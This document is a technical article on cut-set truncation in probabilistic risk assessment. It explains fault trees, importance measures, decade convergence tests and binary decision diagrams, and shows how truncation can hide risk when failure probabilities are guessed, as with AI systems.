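# Cut-set truncation in probabilistic risk assessment, and what it discards when AI failure probabilities are guesses

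## Cut sets, importance measures and the probability cutoff

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), is a method for estimating how likely accidents are in a complex system. It models how small failures, such as a stuck valve or a missed alarm, combine into a large one, and assigns a probability to each combination. The US nuclear power industry has used PRA since the 1980s, and engineers also apply it to spacecraft and chemical plants.

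A model of a whole power plant contains more combinations of failures than a computer can practically list. Analysts therefore choose a probability cutoff, have the software drop any combination below it, and compute the risk from the rest. This step, called truncation, does little harm if the dropped combinations are in fact rare and together add little to the risk. Whether that holds depends on the probabilities used in the model. Pump failure probabilities come from failure records, but many of those for AI systems are guesses. Multiplying several low guesses can put a combination below the cutoff regardless of how often it actually occurs.

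### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a particular accident can happen. The top event is the accident or harm under study. Branches lead down from it to basic events, which are single failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. Each basic event has its own probability. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, credit the idea to Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who worked on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s.

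The top event in one of their trees is a fire protection system failing to respond to a fire. Either a pump that fails to start or blocked nozzles can stop the water, so an OR gate joins those two events. Detection fails only if the smoke detector and the heat detector both miss the fire, so an AND gate joins those. A cut set is any group of basic events that causes the top event. A failed pump together with blocked nozzles is a cut set, although either failure would be enough alone. A cut set is minimal if, after removing any one event, the rest no longer cause the top event. The fire protection tree has three minimal cut sets: {pump}, {nozzles} and {smoke detector, heat detector}. Analysts usually say "cut set" to mean a minimal one.

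*Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives a slightly larger example with six basic events, A to F, and five minimal cut sets: {A}, {B, E}, {C, D, F}, {C, D, E} and {B, C, F}. These are the minimal cut sets of a system whose top event occurs if A occurs or if two barriers both fail. The first barrier fails if B occurs or if C and D both occur. The second fails if E occurs or if C and F both occur. Event C can weaken both barriers at once, as the loss of a shared power supply might.

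### From cut sets to a total

Analysts calculate the probability of a cut set by multiplying the probabilities of its basic events, assuming that the events are statistically independent. A probability of 0.01 for each of the six events reproduces every total that Weglian reports for the example tree. With that value, {A} has a probability of 0.01, {B, E} has a probability of 0.0001, and each three-event cut set has a probability of 0.000001.

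The top event occurs if any cut set occurs, but simply adding the five probabilities counts some situations twice, such as the one in which A, B and E all happen. An exact correction subtracts the probability of every pair of cut sets, adds back every triple, and so on. Andrews and Lunt work out the cost for a tree with 100,000 cut sets: five billion pairs, then about 170 trillion triples, with nearly 100,000 further terms to follow. In practice analysts use one of two approximations. With Q₁ to Qₘ as the probabilities of the m cut sets, these are:

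- Rare-event sum: Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₘ
- Min-cut upper bound: 1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)…(1 − Qₘ)

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, shows that for trees in which an extra failure can never make the system safer, the exact probability never exceeds the min-cut upper bound, which never exceeds the rare-event sum. For the example tree, the exact probability is 0.01010193, the min-cut upper bound is 0.01010197 and the rare-event sum is 0.010103, so the choice hardly matters.

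The min-cut upper bound's overcount matters more when probabilities are large. Smith and Wood (2011) give an example in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*, the manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) PRA program. Two cut sets with probabilities of 0.07 and 0.04 share an event. The bound gives 0.107 instead of the exact 0.096 because the formula treats the cut sets as independent. Weglian calls the overcount "very small" for failure probabilities below one in a thousand, but warns that it can be significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

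Rounding error can also make the upper bound too small. When a cut set's probability Q is around 10⁻¹⁵, the computer rounds 1 − Q to exactly 1, and the cut set drops out of the product. If this happens to most of the list, the NRC manual recommends using the plain sum of the cut set probabilities instead.

### Importance measures

An engineer can learn little from a single total about what to fix. Importance measures rank the basic events, and the three relevant here are calculated by solving the tree with one event's probability changed. P is the ordinary total, P₀ is the total if the event is impossible, and P₁ is the total if it is certain. For event A in the example tree, Weglian gives P = 0.0101, P₀ = 0.000103 and P₁ = 1.

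Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the fraction of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing the event. Weglian computes it as (P − P₀)/P, which for A is (0.0101 − 0.000103)/0.0101, or 0.99.

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which the total rises if the event is certain to occur. It equals P₁/P, which here is 1/0.0101, or about 99. Making a component more reliable does not lower its RAW, as Weglian points out. Only a design change, such as adding a backup, lowers it.

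Birnbaum importance is the difference P₁ − P₀, here 1 − 0.000103, or 0.9999. Weglian's slides print it as the ratio P₁/P₀, which would be about 9,700, but also describe it as the slope of the total against the event's own probability. That slope is the difference, which is how Andrews and Lunt and the NRC manual define the measure. Because the total is a straight line in each event's probability, multiplying the error in a guess by the slope gives the error in the total. If the true probability of A is 0.011 rather than 0.01, the total is too low by almost exactly 0.001.

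Event C appears in three of the five cut sets, yet its FV is only 0.0003, and making it certain raises the total from 0.0101 to 0.0104, a RAW of 1.03. These scores are low largely because A's risk is much greater than that of everything else in the tree. Without A, the total is 0.000103, and making C certain roughly quadruples it.

FV has a second definition that gives slightly different numbers. Andrews and Lunt divide the combined probability of the cut sets containing the event by the total, and SAPHIRE switched to this definition from the subtraction above. In their small example system, with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the division gives 0.665 for the leading event and the subtraction gives 0.628. The two definitions agree for rare events.

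### Why the list of cut sets explodes

Cut sets multiply wherever an AND gate sits above several OR gates. If an accident requires five subsystems to fail, and each can fail in 20 different ways, the tree has only 100 basic events. But a cut set takes one cause from each subsystem, so there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, cut sets. A sixth similar subsystem raises the number to 64 million. Adding safety barriers therefore lengthens the list of cut sets and makes each one less probable.

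*Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (Bouissou, Khan and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the emergency power supply of a French nuclear plant. The model is a BDMP, a fault tree with added rules for standby equipment and repair, and has 81 basic events. With no cutoff, the commercial program RiskSpectrum found 467,474 cut sets in 19 seconds and calculated a failure probability of 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 hours. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, it took one second, kept 1,187 cut sets and gave a probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁴, so discarding more than 99.7% of the cut sets lowered the estimate by less than 1%.

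This is a strong case for truncation where the inputs are sound. The model's failure rates were fictitious, for confidentiality, but realistic in magnitude. The model was also small enough to solve without a cutoff, which is how we know that truncation discarded so little. Models of whole plants contain tens of thousands of basic events, and Bouissou and colleagues call an appropriate cutoff "instrumental" in solving them. One alternative, the binary decision diagram (BDD), gives the exact probability without truncation, but only when the tree is small enough to fit in memory.

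### How a solver applies the cutoff

A solver discards combinations while it is still building them, because listing every cut set before removing the small ones would save no memory. It can do this because multiplying by a probability, which is never more than 1, cannot make a number larger. Once a partial combination falls below the cutoff, adding more events cannot bring it back above. As Jahanian notes, a cut set is never more probable than its least likely event. This also holds when events are dependent, because the probability that two events both occur is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and that second factor is also at most 1.

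The solver starts at the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. An AND gate puts its inputs into the same combination, while an OR gate splits one combination into several. For the EPRI tree, with every probability at 0.01 and a cutoff of 10⁻⁵, the process runs like this:

| Combination so far | Product so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻² | complete, kept |
| B, and some failure of the second barrier | 10⁻² | expanded |
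| C, D, and some failure of the second barrier | 10⁻⁴ | expanded |
| B, E | 10⁻⁴ | complete, kept |
| B, C, F | 10⁻⁶ | dropped |
| C, D, E | 10⁻⁶ | dropped |
| C, D, F | 10⁻⁶ | dropped |

The last row began as C, D, C, F, and the solver removed the repeated C. It also removes any combination that contains a smaller cut set already on the list, a step called absorption. With a higher cutoff of 10⁻³, the solver would have discarded the pair C, D at the third row, before processing any cause of failure in the second barrier.

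SAPHIRE takes two shortcuts that drop material even earlier. The first comes before SAPHIRE starts solving the tree, when it sets to "false" every basic event whose own probability is below the cutoff, so the event can no longer occur anywhere in the tree. The NRC manual's justification is that such an event has "negligible probability of occurring". That may be a finding for a valve with a long test history, but it only restates the guess when the event's probability was guessed.

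The other shortcut applies to branches whose events appear nowhere else in the tree. The solver calculates an upper bound on the probability of any single cut set in the branch, and deletes the whole branch unexpanded if the bound is below the cutoff. For an AND gate the bound is the product of the bounds on its inputs, and for an OR gate it is the largest of them. Suppose each of the 100 causes in the five-subsystem tree has a probability of 0.001. The bound on each subsystem is then 0.001, and the bound on all five together is 10⁻¹⁵. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, the solver deletes the entire tree in one step. Each of the 3.2 million deleted cut sets is a hundred thousand times smaller than the cutoff, but together they come to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, some thirty times the cutoff. The rule keeps every cut set above the cutoff but doesn't limit the total probability of those it deletes.

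In a nuclear PRA the cutoff is usually a frequency. An accident sequence starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, which has a yearly frequency. The fault trees give the probability that the safety systems then fail. Adding up the frequencies of the sequences that damage the reactor core gives the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of such accidents per year and the main result of the assessment. Before it solves the trees, SAPHIRE divides the cutoff by the frequency of the initiating event to get a probability cutoff. For an initiating event expected once a century, a cutoff of 10⁻¹² per year becomes a probability cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰.

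### What the saved list can no longer show

Truncating the EPRI tree at 10⁻⁵ leaves only {A} and {B, E} in the saved list of cut sets. The total falls by only 0.03%, but C, D and F no longer appear in the results. If an analyst later learns that C is certain to occur and sets its probability to 1 in the saved list, the total stays at 0.0101, whereas the full tree would give 0.0104. Calculations from the saved list also give C an FV of 0, a Birnbaum importance of 0 and a RAW of exactly 1, the same values as an event that has no bearing on the accident.

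Weglian advises analysts that they may need to solve the model again with events set to 1 to get accurate RAW and Birnbaum values, especially for low-probability events. When a SAPHIRE user fixes an event as certain or impossible in the tree, the program marks the affected trees as needing new cut sets. Changing a number in an existing cut-set list is quicker, and Weglian also teaches it as a way to run sensitivity studies, but it works only for events still on the list.

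Uncertainty analysis also misses the discarded cut sets. SAPHIRE lets the analyst give each event a range of possible probabilities, then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and recomputes the total from cut sets it has already generated. RiskSpectrum likewise generates its list once and recalculates it for each change of inputs, as Bouissou and colleagues explain. An analyst may therefore enter a very wide range for C to reflect real uncertainty and see no effect, because the solver dropped C's cut sets based on a single central value.

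Weglian points out that truncation lowers the computed total, while the double counting in the min-cut upper bound raises it. As an analyst lowers the cutoff and includes more cut sets, the computed total at some point passes the true one, and the analyst can't tell when. So a truncated min-cut upper bound is an upper bound only for the cut sets that were kept.

### Kinds of cutoff

The cutoffs described so far are absolute, meaning that the same fixed probability or frequency applies to every cut set. A relative cutoff is a fraction of another quantity, commonly the total, so that a cut set stays if it contributes more than, say, a millionth of the total. This adapts the cutoff to the system. An absolute cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ keeps even very small contributors in a system that fails once in a hundred demands, but it would discard nearly every cut set in one that fails once in ten billion. However,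 the total is unknown until the solver has finished, so the analyst has to estimate it or solve the tree more than once. Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009), in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance*, combined an absolute threshold with a relative one, aiming to get accurate importance measures for every event from one list. On a model of a 900-megawatt French reactor, their method reached the same accuracy with a much shorter list.

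A third approach ignores probability and limits the number of events in a cut set. A limit of two would keep {A} and {B, E} in the EPRI tree, the same result as the cutoff of 10⁻⁵, and a limit of three would keep all five. A wrong guess about C's probability cannot affect which cut sets are kept, which is useful when the estimates are poor. However, the limit can discard relatively probable cut sets. Ten independent events that each have an even chance of occurring will all occur together about once in a thousand tries, yet a limit of nine would remove that combination. SAPHIRE offers this option, a limit on the number of separate locations in a cut set, and a variant, used mostly for earthquakes, in which removal also depends on whether any single event in the cut set is improbable.

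### An old habit

By the early 1980s, the fault trees for a nuclear plant often had more than 1,000 basic events and 1,000 gates. To make the problem manageable, analysts usually ignored every cut set below a cutoff that each analyst "subjectively selected", according to Modarres and Dezfuli (1984) in *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees*. Analysts had no way to estimate the error this introduced, and Modarres and Dezfuli reported that the resulting uncertainty had been a concern in PRA calculations. They proposed to truncate on size and probability together, using the number of events in the tree and the highest probability among them to calculate the largest possible error.

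The plain probability cutoff nevertheless remained the normal choice. The *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual* (Russell, Atwood and colleagues, 1993) called it the "first and most common method", and the 2011 edition repeats the phrase. Analysts still need a cutoff because they have used faster computers to build bigger models. Aras, Farag and colleagues (2023) report in *Refining Processing Engines from SAPHIRE* that the newest models sometimes need more computing resources than are available. Their solver reads truncation levels from its input file. The analyst still chooses the cutoff before seeing which cut sets it will remove.

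## What mathematics can say about the discarded cut sets

Truncation can only lower the estimated risk, at least in a fault tree where an extra failure never makes the system safer. The top event occurs if any cut set occurs, so deleting cut sets removes ways for the accident to happen and adds none. The size of the error is much harder to find, because the solver never finishes building most of the cut sets it drops. Rauzy, in *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies*, calls cutoffs an optimistic approximation and warns that in theory "nothing can prevent cutoffs from producing flawed results".

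### Two errors with opposite signs

Unlike truncation, overcounting raises the total. The three formulas keep their order on a truncated list, with the exact probability of the retained cut sets lowest because the min-cut upper bound and the rare-event sum both overcount. But the true probability of the top event can lie anywhere above that figure, so any of the three may come closest to it.

An exact calculation on an already truncated list is therefore the least cautious choice. Steve Epstein, a PRA software developer, made this point to US reactor safety advisers in testimony printed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and Probability Risk Assessment Subcommittee* (2007). A European group had asked Epstein to review a plan to truncate first and then calculate the exact probability of the surviving cut sets with a binary decision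 diagram (BDD). Epstein objected that analysts want the probability that the system fails, not the probability of the retained list. The cruder formulas overcount, which makes up for some of what truncation removed.

A small system makes the point with numbers. Six identical components each fail with probability 0.1, and the system fails if any three of them do. There are 20 cut sets, each with a probability of 0.001. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, give the exact probability as 0.01585 and the rare-event sum as 0.02. The min-cut upper bound is 0.0198. Now suppose the model also contains a great many tiny cut sets, on separate equipment, and truncation discards them all. The three formulas still give the same answers, but the best one depends on how much was discarded:

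| Discarded remainder | True probability | Closest formula on the retained list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0159 | exact (BDD), 0.0159 |
| 0.004 | 0.0198 | min-cut upper bound, 0.0198 |
| 0.010 | 0.0257 | rare-event sum, 0.0200 |

In the last row, all three values are too low, and the BDD value is the lowest. Epstein told the advisers about a real case of this kind, the service water system at the Seabrook plant, where even the rare-event sum was too low by a factor of ten.

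The errors from overcounting and truncation partly cancel within a single total, but they can compound when two estimates are compared. If two accident sequences are equally likely, and overcounting doubles the estimate for one while truncation halves the estimate for the other, the first looks four times as likely as the second. Ratios such as RAW can be distorted in the same way, because truncation can shrink the numerator while overcounting inflates the denominator.

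An analyst can't count on the rare-event sum's overcounting to offset the discarded cut sets. Collet (1996), in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, found the sum accurate whenever all the basic events have low probabilities. If the guesses are low, there is therefore little overcounting to make up for what truncation leaves out.

### A million small cut sets

Epstein and Rauzy give an example of how much truncation can understate risk. A solver keeps 1,000 cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and discards a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each. The retained cut sets add up to 10⁻⁶ and the discarded ones to 10⁻⁵. The saved list therefore holds only 9% of the total risk of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, although every cut set on it is a hundred times more probable than any discarded one. Epstein and Rauzy say that most practitioners largely ignore the problem.

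The usual check on a cutoff is a decade test: lower the cutoff tenfold and see whether the total changes much. Here is what the test would find:

| Cutoff | Cut sets kept | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1,001,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Lowering the truncation limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ changes nothing, so the model passes the test. Lowering it by another factor of ten would reveal the hidden group in this case, but the group could lie even lower. The same risk would require ten million cut sets at 10⁻¹² each, or a hundred million at 10⁻¹³.

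The five-subsystem tree described earlier can produce such numbers with only 100 basic events. If each event has a probability of 0.01, each of the tree's 3.2 million cut sets has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, yet all five subsystems fail together with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the same model has one other cut set, with a probability of 10⁻⁶. Cutoffs of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ both give a total of 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of about 200.

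A gap like this is improbable in a plant model, where the failure probabilities come from records and take many different values, so their products are spread over every decade. It is more likely when the probabilities are guesses, because guesses tend to be round numbers. If an analyst gives every event a probability of 0.01, cut sets can only have probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and so on, and every second decade is empty. In the EPRI example tree, which behaves this way, lowering the cutoff from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ leaves the total unchanged even though three of the five cut sets are still missing. With inputs like these, a step of one decade is too small to be a useful test of the cutoff.

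### A small remainder with a large importance

Even when the remainder really is small, truncation can hide an event that matters a great deal. Epstein showed this in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission testimony with a system that has only two cut sets. It fails if A and P both occur, or if B and Q both occur. The following version uses different probabilities:

- A has a probability of 10⁻³ and P of 10⁻⁴, so the pair has a probability of 10⁻⁷.
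- B has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and Q of 10⁻³, so the pair has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

A cutoff of 10⁻⁹ drops B and Q, which make up 0.1% of the total. If B were certain to occur, however, the system would fail whenever Q did, about once in a thousand times. Dividing that by the ordinary total gives B's RAW:

| | Full model | Saved list |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.001 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁷ |
| RAW of A | 999 | 1,000 |
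| RAW of B | 9,991 | 1 |

B is ten times as important as A by this measure, but no saved cut set contains B, so its RAW is calculated as 1, like that of event C in the truncated EPRI tree. Solving the model again with B's probability set to 1 would correct the RAW, though Rauzy notes that recomputing all the cut sets for each change takes a lot of computation.

A decade test on the total also misses this. Lowering the cutoff to 10⁻¹⁰ restores the second pair and raises the total by 0.1%, well within what most analysts would accept as stable, but it raises B's RAW from 1 to almost 10,000.

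Let b be B's probability, r the product of the other events' probabilities in one of B's cut sets, P the total and C the cutoff. The solver drops the cut set if b × r < C, so r in a dropped cut set can be anything up to C/b. Making B certain would add about r to the total. Dropping one cut set can therefore understate B's RAW by up to C/(b × P), and this limit rises as the guess for b falls. To keep the understatement below 1, the cutoff must be no higher than b × P. In the example, that is 10⁻¹⁴, a hundred thousand times lower than the cutoff used.

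In the example, if the true probability of B is 10⁻³ rather than the guessed 10⁻⁷, the system fails eleven times as often as the model predicts. If the analyst had guessed 10⁻⁶, the second pair would have reached the cutoff and stayed on the list, where a later sensitivity study could have found it.

### Estimating the remainder

The simplest upper limit on the remainder is the number of discarded cut sets multiplied by the cutoff, because each discarded cut set is below the cutoff. Calculating this limit requires counting the minimal cut sets, which is intractable in general for a large tree. The limit is also loose. A billion discarded cut sets and a cutoff of 10⁻¹² give a maximum of 10⁻³, far above the total risk in most nuclear models. Researchers have looked for tighter estimates that need less computation.

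Jung, Yang and Ha (2004), in *Development of Measures for the Truncation Uncertainty in Fault Tree Analysis*, use the cut sets that the solver FTREX drops last. FTREX finds modules, which are branches independent of the rest of the tree, and treats each one as a single event with the probability of its most likely cut set. It solves this simplified tree with the cutoff, then expands the modules. A combination can survive the simplified stage because its most likely version is above the cutoff, then lose most of its other versions when the modules are expanded.

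The paper's example is abc(d+e+f)(g+h+i+j)(k+l+m), where a plus sign means "or". It stands for 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cut sets. In the extreme case, only the most likely one, abcdgk, clears the cutoff. The solver has the other 35 available when it drops them, so adding up their probabilities takes hardly any extra work. (The paper counts only 12 discarded cut sets because it leaves out those that contain d, g or k.)

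With a cutoff of 10⁻ᵏ, let Pₖ be the total from the retained cut sets, Lₖ the total from those dropped at the expansion step, and Eₖ the total from those dropped earlier, which nobody can compute. The remainder is Lₖ + Eₖ, and the two measures are:

- Lower bound: Lₖ
- Approximation: Lₖ + (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁)

The approximation replaces the unknown Eₖ with the amount the total rose when the cutoff was last lowered by a factor of ten. The journal version of the work is *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis* (2005).

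Both measures took less than 0.2 seconds to calculate on a model of the Ulchin plant in South Korea. The lower bound fell below 1% of the total at a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹, but the approximation did not until 10⁻¹³. The approximation assumes that each tenfold reduction in the cutoff adds less than the one before. That assumption guarantees only that the next reduction will add no more than the last did. If the gains halve each time, all future gains together equal the latest one, but if they shrink by only 10% each time, they total nine times the latest.

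In the million-cut-set example the assumption fails because the total stays flat as the cutoff falls and then jumps. Lowering the cutoff by the last factor of ten, to 10⁻¹⁰, adds nothing to the total. Even the most likely discarded cut set is below the cutoff, so the solver drops them all before the expansion step. Both measures are therefore zero, although the true remainder is 10⁻⁵.

**Sampling.** Choi and Cho (2005), in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, use Monte Carlo simulation. The program decides at random, according to the given probabilities, which basic events occur. It then checks whether the full fault tree gives an accident and whether any retained cut set has occurred. An accident with no retained cut set is a hit: the discarded cut sets alone caused it. With n hits in N samples:

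- Estimated remainder: d = n/N
- Variance of the estimate: d(1 − d)/(N − 1)

The method requires the full tree but not a list of the discarded cut sets. It assumes that events are independent and that extra failures never help the system.

Two tricks make the sampling fast enough to be practical. In the first, the program multiplies the probabilities of all the events that occurred in a sample. If the product is above the cutoff, the sample cannot be a hit, because any cut set among those events is at least as probable as the product and must be on the retained list. The second trick, dagger sampling, uses one random number for many samples. For an event with a probability of 0.01, a single number determines which of the next 100 samples the event occurs in.

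Choi and Cho tried this on a tree with 677 basic events. A cutoff of 10⁻⁸ kept 230 cut sets with a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. They estimated the remainder from 100 million samples at 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, a little under 1% of that total. The run took less than seven minutes on a desktop computer of the time. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ there were no hits, and they give the upper 95% limit as zero. That limit is too low, because with N samples a remainder as large as 3/N, here 3 × 10⁻⁸, would still produce no hits about one time in twenty.

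Sampling works in the million-cut-set example, where the decade test fails. 100 million samples would produce about 1,000 hits, enough to measure the remainder to within a few percent. Sampling is much worse at measuring the hidden importance of a rare event. B and Q occur together in one sample out of ten billion, so 100 million samples would almost certainly miss the combination. Choi and Cho also correct RAW values by sampling, and raised one event's from 8.5 to 11.1, but the formula divides by the event's own probability, which magnifies the sampling noise most for events with the lowest guessed probabilities. Simulation is still used alongside cut sets, and *A Hybrid Approach for a Multi-unit Probabilistic Risk Model* (Soga, Higo and Miura, 2024) combines the two for sites with several reactors.

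**Limits based on size.** Some methods give a guaranteed maximum instead of an estimate, for lists that keep only cut sets with up to s events. Modarres and Dezfuli assumed the worst on two counts: that every group of k events is a cut set, and that every event is as probable as the likeliest one. With N events and a highest probability of p, the remainder cannot exceed

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ, summed over all k greater than s,

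where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from N. A later method by Hughes used each event's own probability but still treated every group as a cut set.

Kervegant, Limnios and colleagues (1992), in *Évaluation probabiliste approchée des grands arbres de défaillance*, show that Hughes's limit can be far too high. If only two of 1,000 events can cause the accident alone, and each event has a probability of 0.0002, Hughes's method puts the probability of the single-event cut sets at 0.16, when the right figure is 0.0004. They tightened the limit by using the maximum number of cut sets and the length of the longest, which fault tree software can often supply. For each cut set size, they calculate a new limit from these two numbers and the event probabilities, ranked from highest to lowest, and use the smaller of that limit and Hughes's.

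For a tree with 12 events, the maximum relative error fell from 590% to 0.69%. For a tree with 66 events, it fell from 2,360% to 165%, and only after the analyst had also split the tree into two cases according to whether one chosen event occurred. The true error was then about 1%. The guarantee is valid, but even on a tree of modest size it may be too loose to show that a cutoff is acceptable, and splitting a tree by hand takes an analyst's time.

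All of these methods take the basic event probabilities as given. In the two-pair system, a perfect estimator would put the remainder at 10⁻¹⁰, which is correct for the model. But if B's probability is really 10⁻³ and not the guessed 10⁻⁷, the dropped pair is ten thousand times more probable than the estimate, and no calculation that starts from the guess can reveal the error.

### How a binary decision diagram avoids truncation

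A BDD gets round the problem by not listing cut sets at all. It takes the basic events in a fixed order and splits the calculation at each one into two cases, the event occurring or not occurring. For an event v with probability p:

P(top event) = p × P(top event if v occurs) + (1 − p) × P(top event if v does not occur)

Repeating this for every event would double the number of cases each time. The diagram reduces that number by merging cases that leave the same question to answer, so the question is stored only once, and by skipping an event when it makes no difference to the outcome.

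Yue, Larangeira and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation and Implementation of Quantification Methods for Probabilistic Contingency Analysis*, work through a system that fails if any two of three components fail. Each fails with probability p. Three paths through the diagram lead to failure:

- the first and second components fail: p²
- the first fails, the second works, the third fails: p²(1 − p)
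- the first works, the second and third fail: p²(1 − p)

No two of these can happen at once, so adding their probabilities gives the exact answer, 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1 that is 0.028, compared with 0.030 from the rare-event sum and 0.0297 from the min-cut upper bound. The diagram also gives exact importance measures, since treating an event as certain only requires following one branch wherever that event appears. It would give the correct RAW for B in the two-pair system.

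The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which depends heavily on the order of the events. Suppose a system has 20 pairs of components and fails if both members of any pair fail. The diagram has 40 nodes if the order keeps each pair together, but about two million if one member of every pair comes before any of their partners, because it then needs a separate branch for each combination of failures among the first 20 components. With 40 pairs, the figures are 80 and about two trillion.

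Finding the best order is itself a hard problem. Rauzy reports that rules of thumb work well on one model and badly on another, and that methods for reordering events during the calculation, though successful in circuit design, are much too slow for large reliability models. Starting again with a new order is often better. A good order doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Calculating a fault tree's exact probability is #P-hard, even when the tree has only AND and OR gates, and nobody knows a method for #P-hard problems that stays fast as they grow.

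Analysts have nevertheless solved some large models exactly. Epstein and Rauzy did so for all 181 accident sequences of one nuclear model. Epstein told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advisers that Olivier Nusbaumer had solved a very large fault tree for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland without truncation, and showed them a diagram from Nusbaumer's thesis that encoded a billion cut sets in 37,000 nodes. These solutions relied on strategies fitted to particular models. Rauzy still judged exact evaluation of large nuclear event-tree models to be out of reach in general. Even finding the cut sets remains hard enough that Saidi, Deleplanque and colleagues (2026) are trying quantum hardware on it in *Quantum Annealing Approaches for Minimal Cut Set Identification in Fault Trees*.

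Commercial software has settled on a compromise. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026), in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, describe how RiskSpectrum builds a BDD from the most probable part of its cut-set list and applies the min-cut upper bound to the rest. The user sets a maximum number of nodes. If the diagram exceeds it, the program moves more of the list into the approximate part. In the basic case it combines the two results as

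Q = Q₁ + (1 − Q₁) × Q₂,

where Q₁ comes from the BDD and Q₂ from the min-cut upper bound.

The aim is to reduce overcounting in models of strong earthquakes, where many components are likely to fail together. Boufenar and Merrouche (2025) recommend BDDs for the same purpose and consider cut sets sufficient in most other cases. Using BDDs for earthquakes makes sense because the overcount can be large. But the BDD starts from a list the solver has already truncated, so it cannot restore anything the cutoff removed.

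### Truncating early or late

Since solvers discard combinations while they are still building them, one might suspect that they lose more than they would by listing every cut set and then removing the small ones. Rauzy proved that they need not. *A Modern Fairy Tale*, a critique of truncated BDDs, states the theorem as

MCS(F/C) = MCS(F)/C

F is the fault tree written as a logical formula, C is the cutoff, and MCS means "the minimal cut sets of". F/C is the formula after truncation. A complete state of the system specifies, for every event, whether it has occurred. F/C keeps the complete states that cause the top event and in which the probabilities of the events that occurred multiply to at least C. By the theorem, the minimal cut sets of F/C are exactly those that would remain if the solver found all the minimal cut sets of F first and then applied the cutoff.

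In a tree of AND and OR gates, if a cut set is above the cutoff, so is the state in which only its events occur, and the cut set therefore stays on the list. Conversely, any state that survives the cutoff contains a cut set made up of some or all of the events that occur in that state. Removing probabilities from a product cannot make it smaller, so this cut set is also above the cutoff.

The early deletions described in the previous section therefore remove no cut sets that the cutoff would have kept, as long as the solver measures combinations in this way. Models with repair and standby equipment need more care, because a cut set's probability is no longer a simple product. Bouissou and colleagues note that the solver must then make a cautious estimate of each unfinished cut set's probability before comparing it with the cutoff.

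The theorem concerns which cut sets survive and does not bound the probability of the rest. It also fails if the solver includes the probabilities of events not occurring when it compares a branch with the cutoff. *A Modern Fairy Tale* considers a system that fails if any one of many events occurs, and a BDD that drops a branch once the branch's full probability is below the cutoff. Suppose each event has a probability of 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.01. The branch in which none of the first 44 events occurs has a probability of 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, so the program deletes it. This also discards the 45th event and all later ones, although each would cause the failure by itself and has a probability ten times the cutoff. In formulas that contain "not", the same rule can also introduce false cut sets, so the estimate may be too high or too low.

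## Nuclear rules for testing convergence, and one plant's results

US nuclear plants use the decade test because an industry standard calls for it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish the standard. A utility that wants the NRC to rely on its PRA usually shows that the PRA meets this standard.

### The 5% example

Under requirements QU-B2 and QU-B3 of the 2009 edition, analysts must set the cutoff low enough to keep every significant accident sequence. They find that level by lowering the cutoff in steps until the total converges. The standard's example of sufficient convergence is a change in the total of less than 5% when the cutoff was last lowered by a factor of ten.

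Ameren Missouri's *Supplemental Information for Response to March 12, 2012 Information Request* (2020), a filing on the Callaway nuclear plant, describes the same practice under the 2013 edition. Analysts apply the 5% figure to both the CDF and the large early release frequency (LERF). LERF is the yearly frequency of accidents that release radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

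The 5% figure applies only to the gain from the last step. The discarded remainder can be several times larger if later gains shrink slowly. Since 5% is just an example, a utility can argue that its model has converged without meeting it, as Ameren did.

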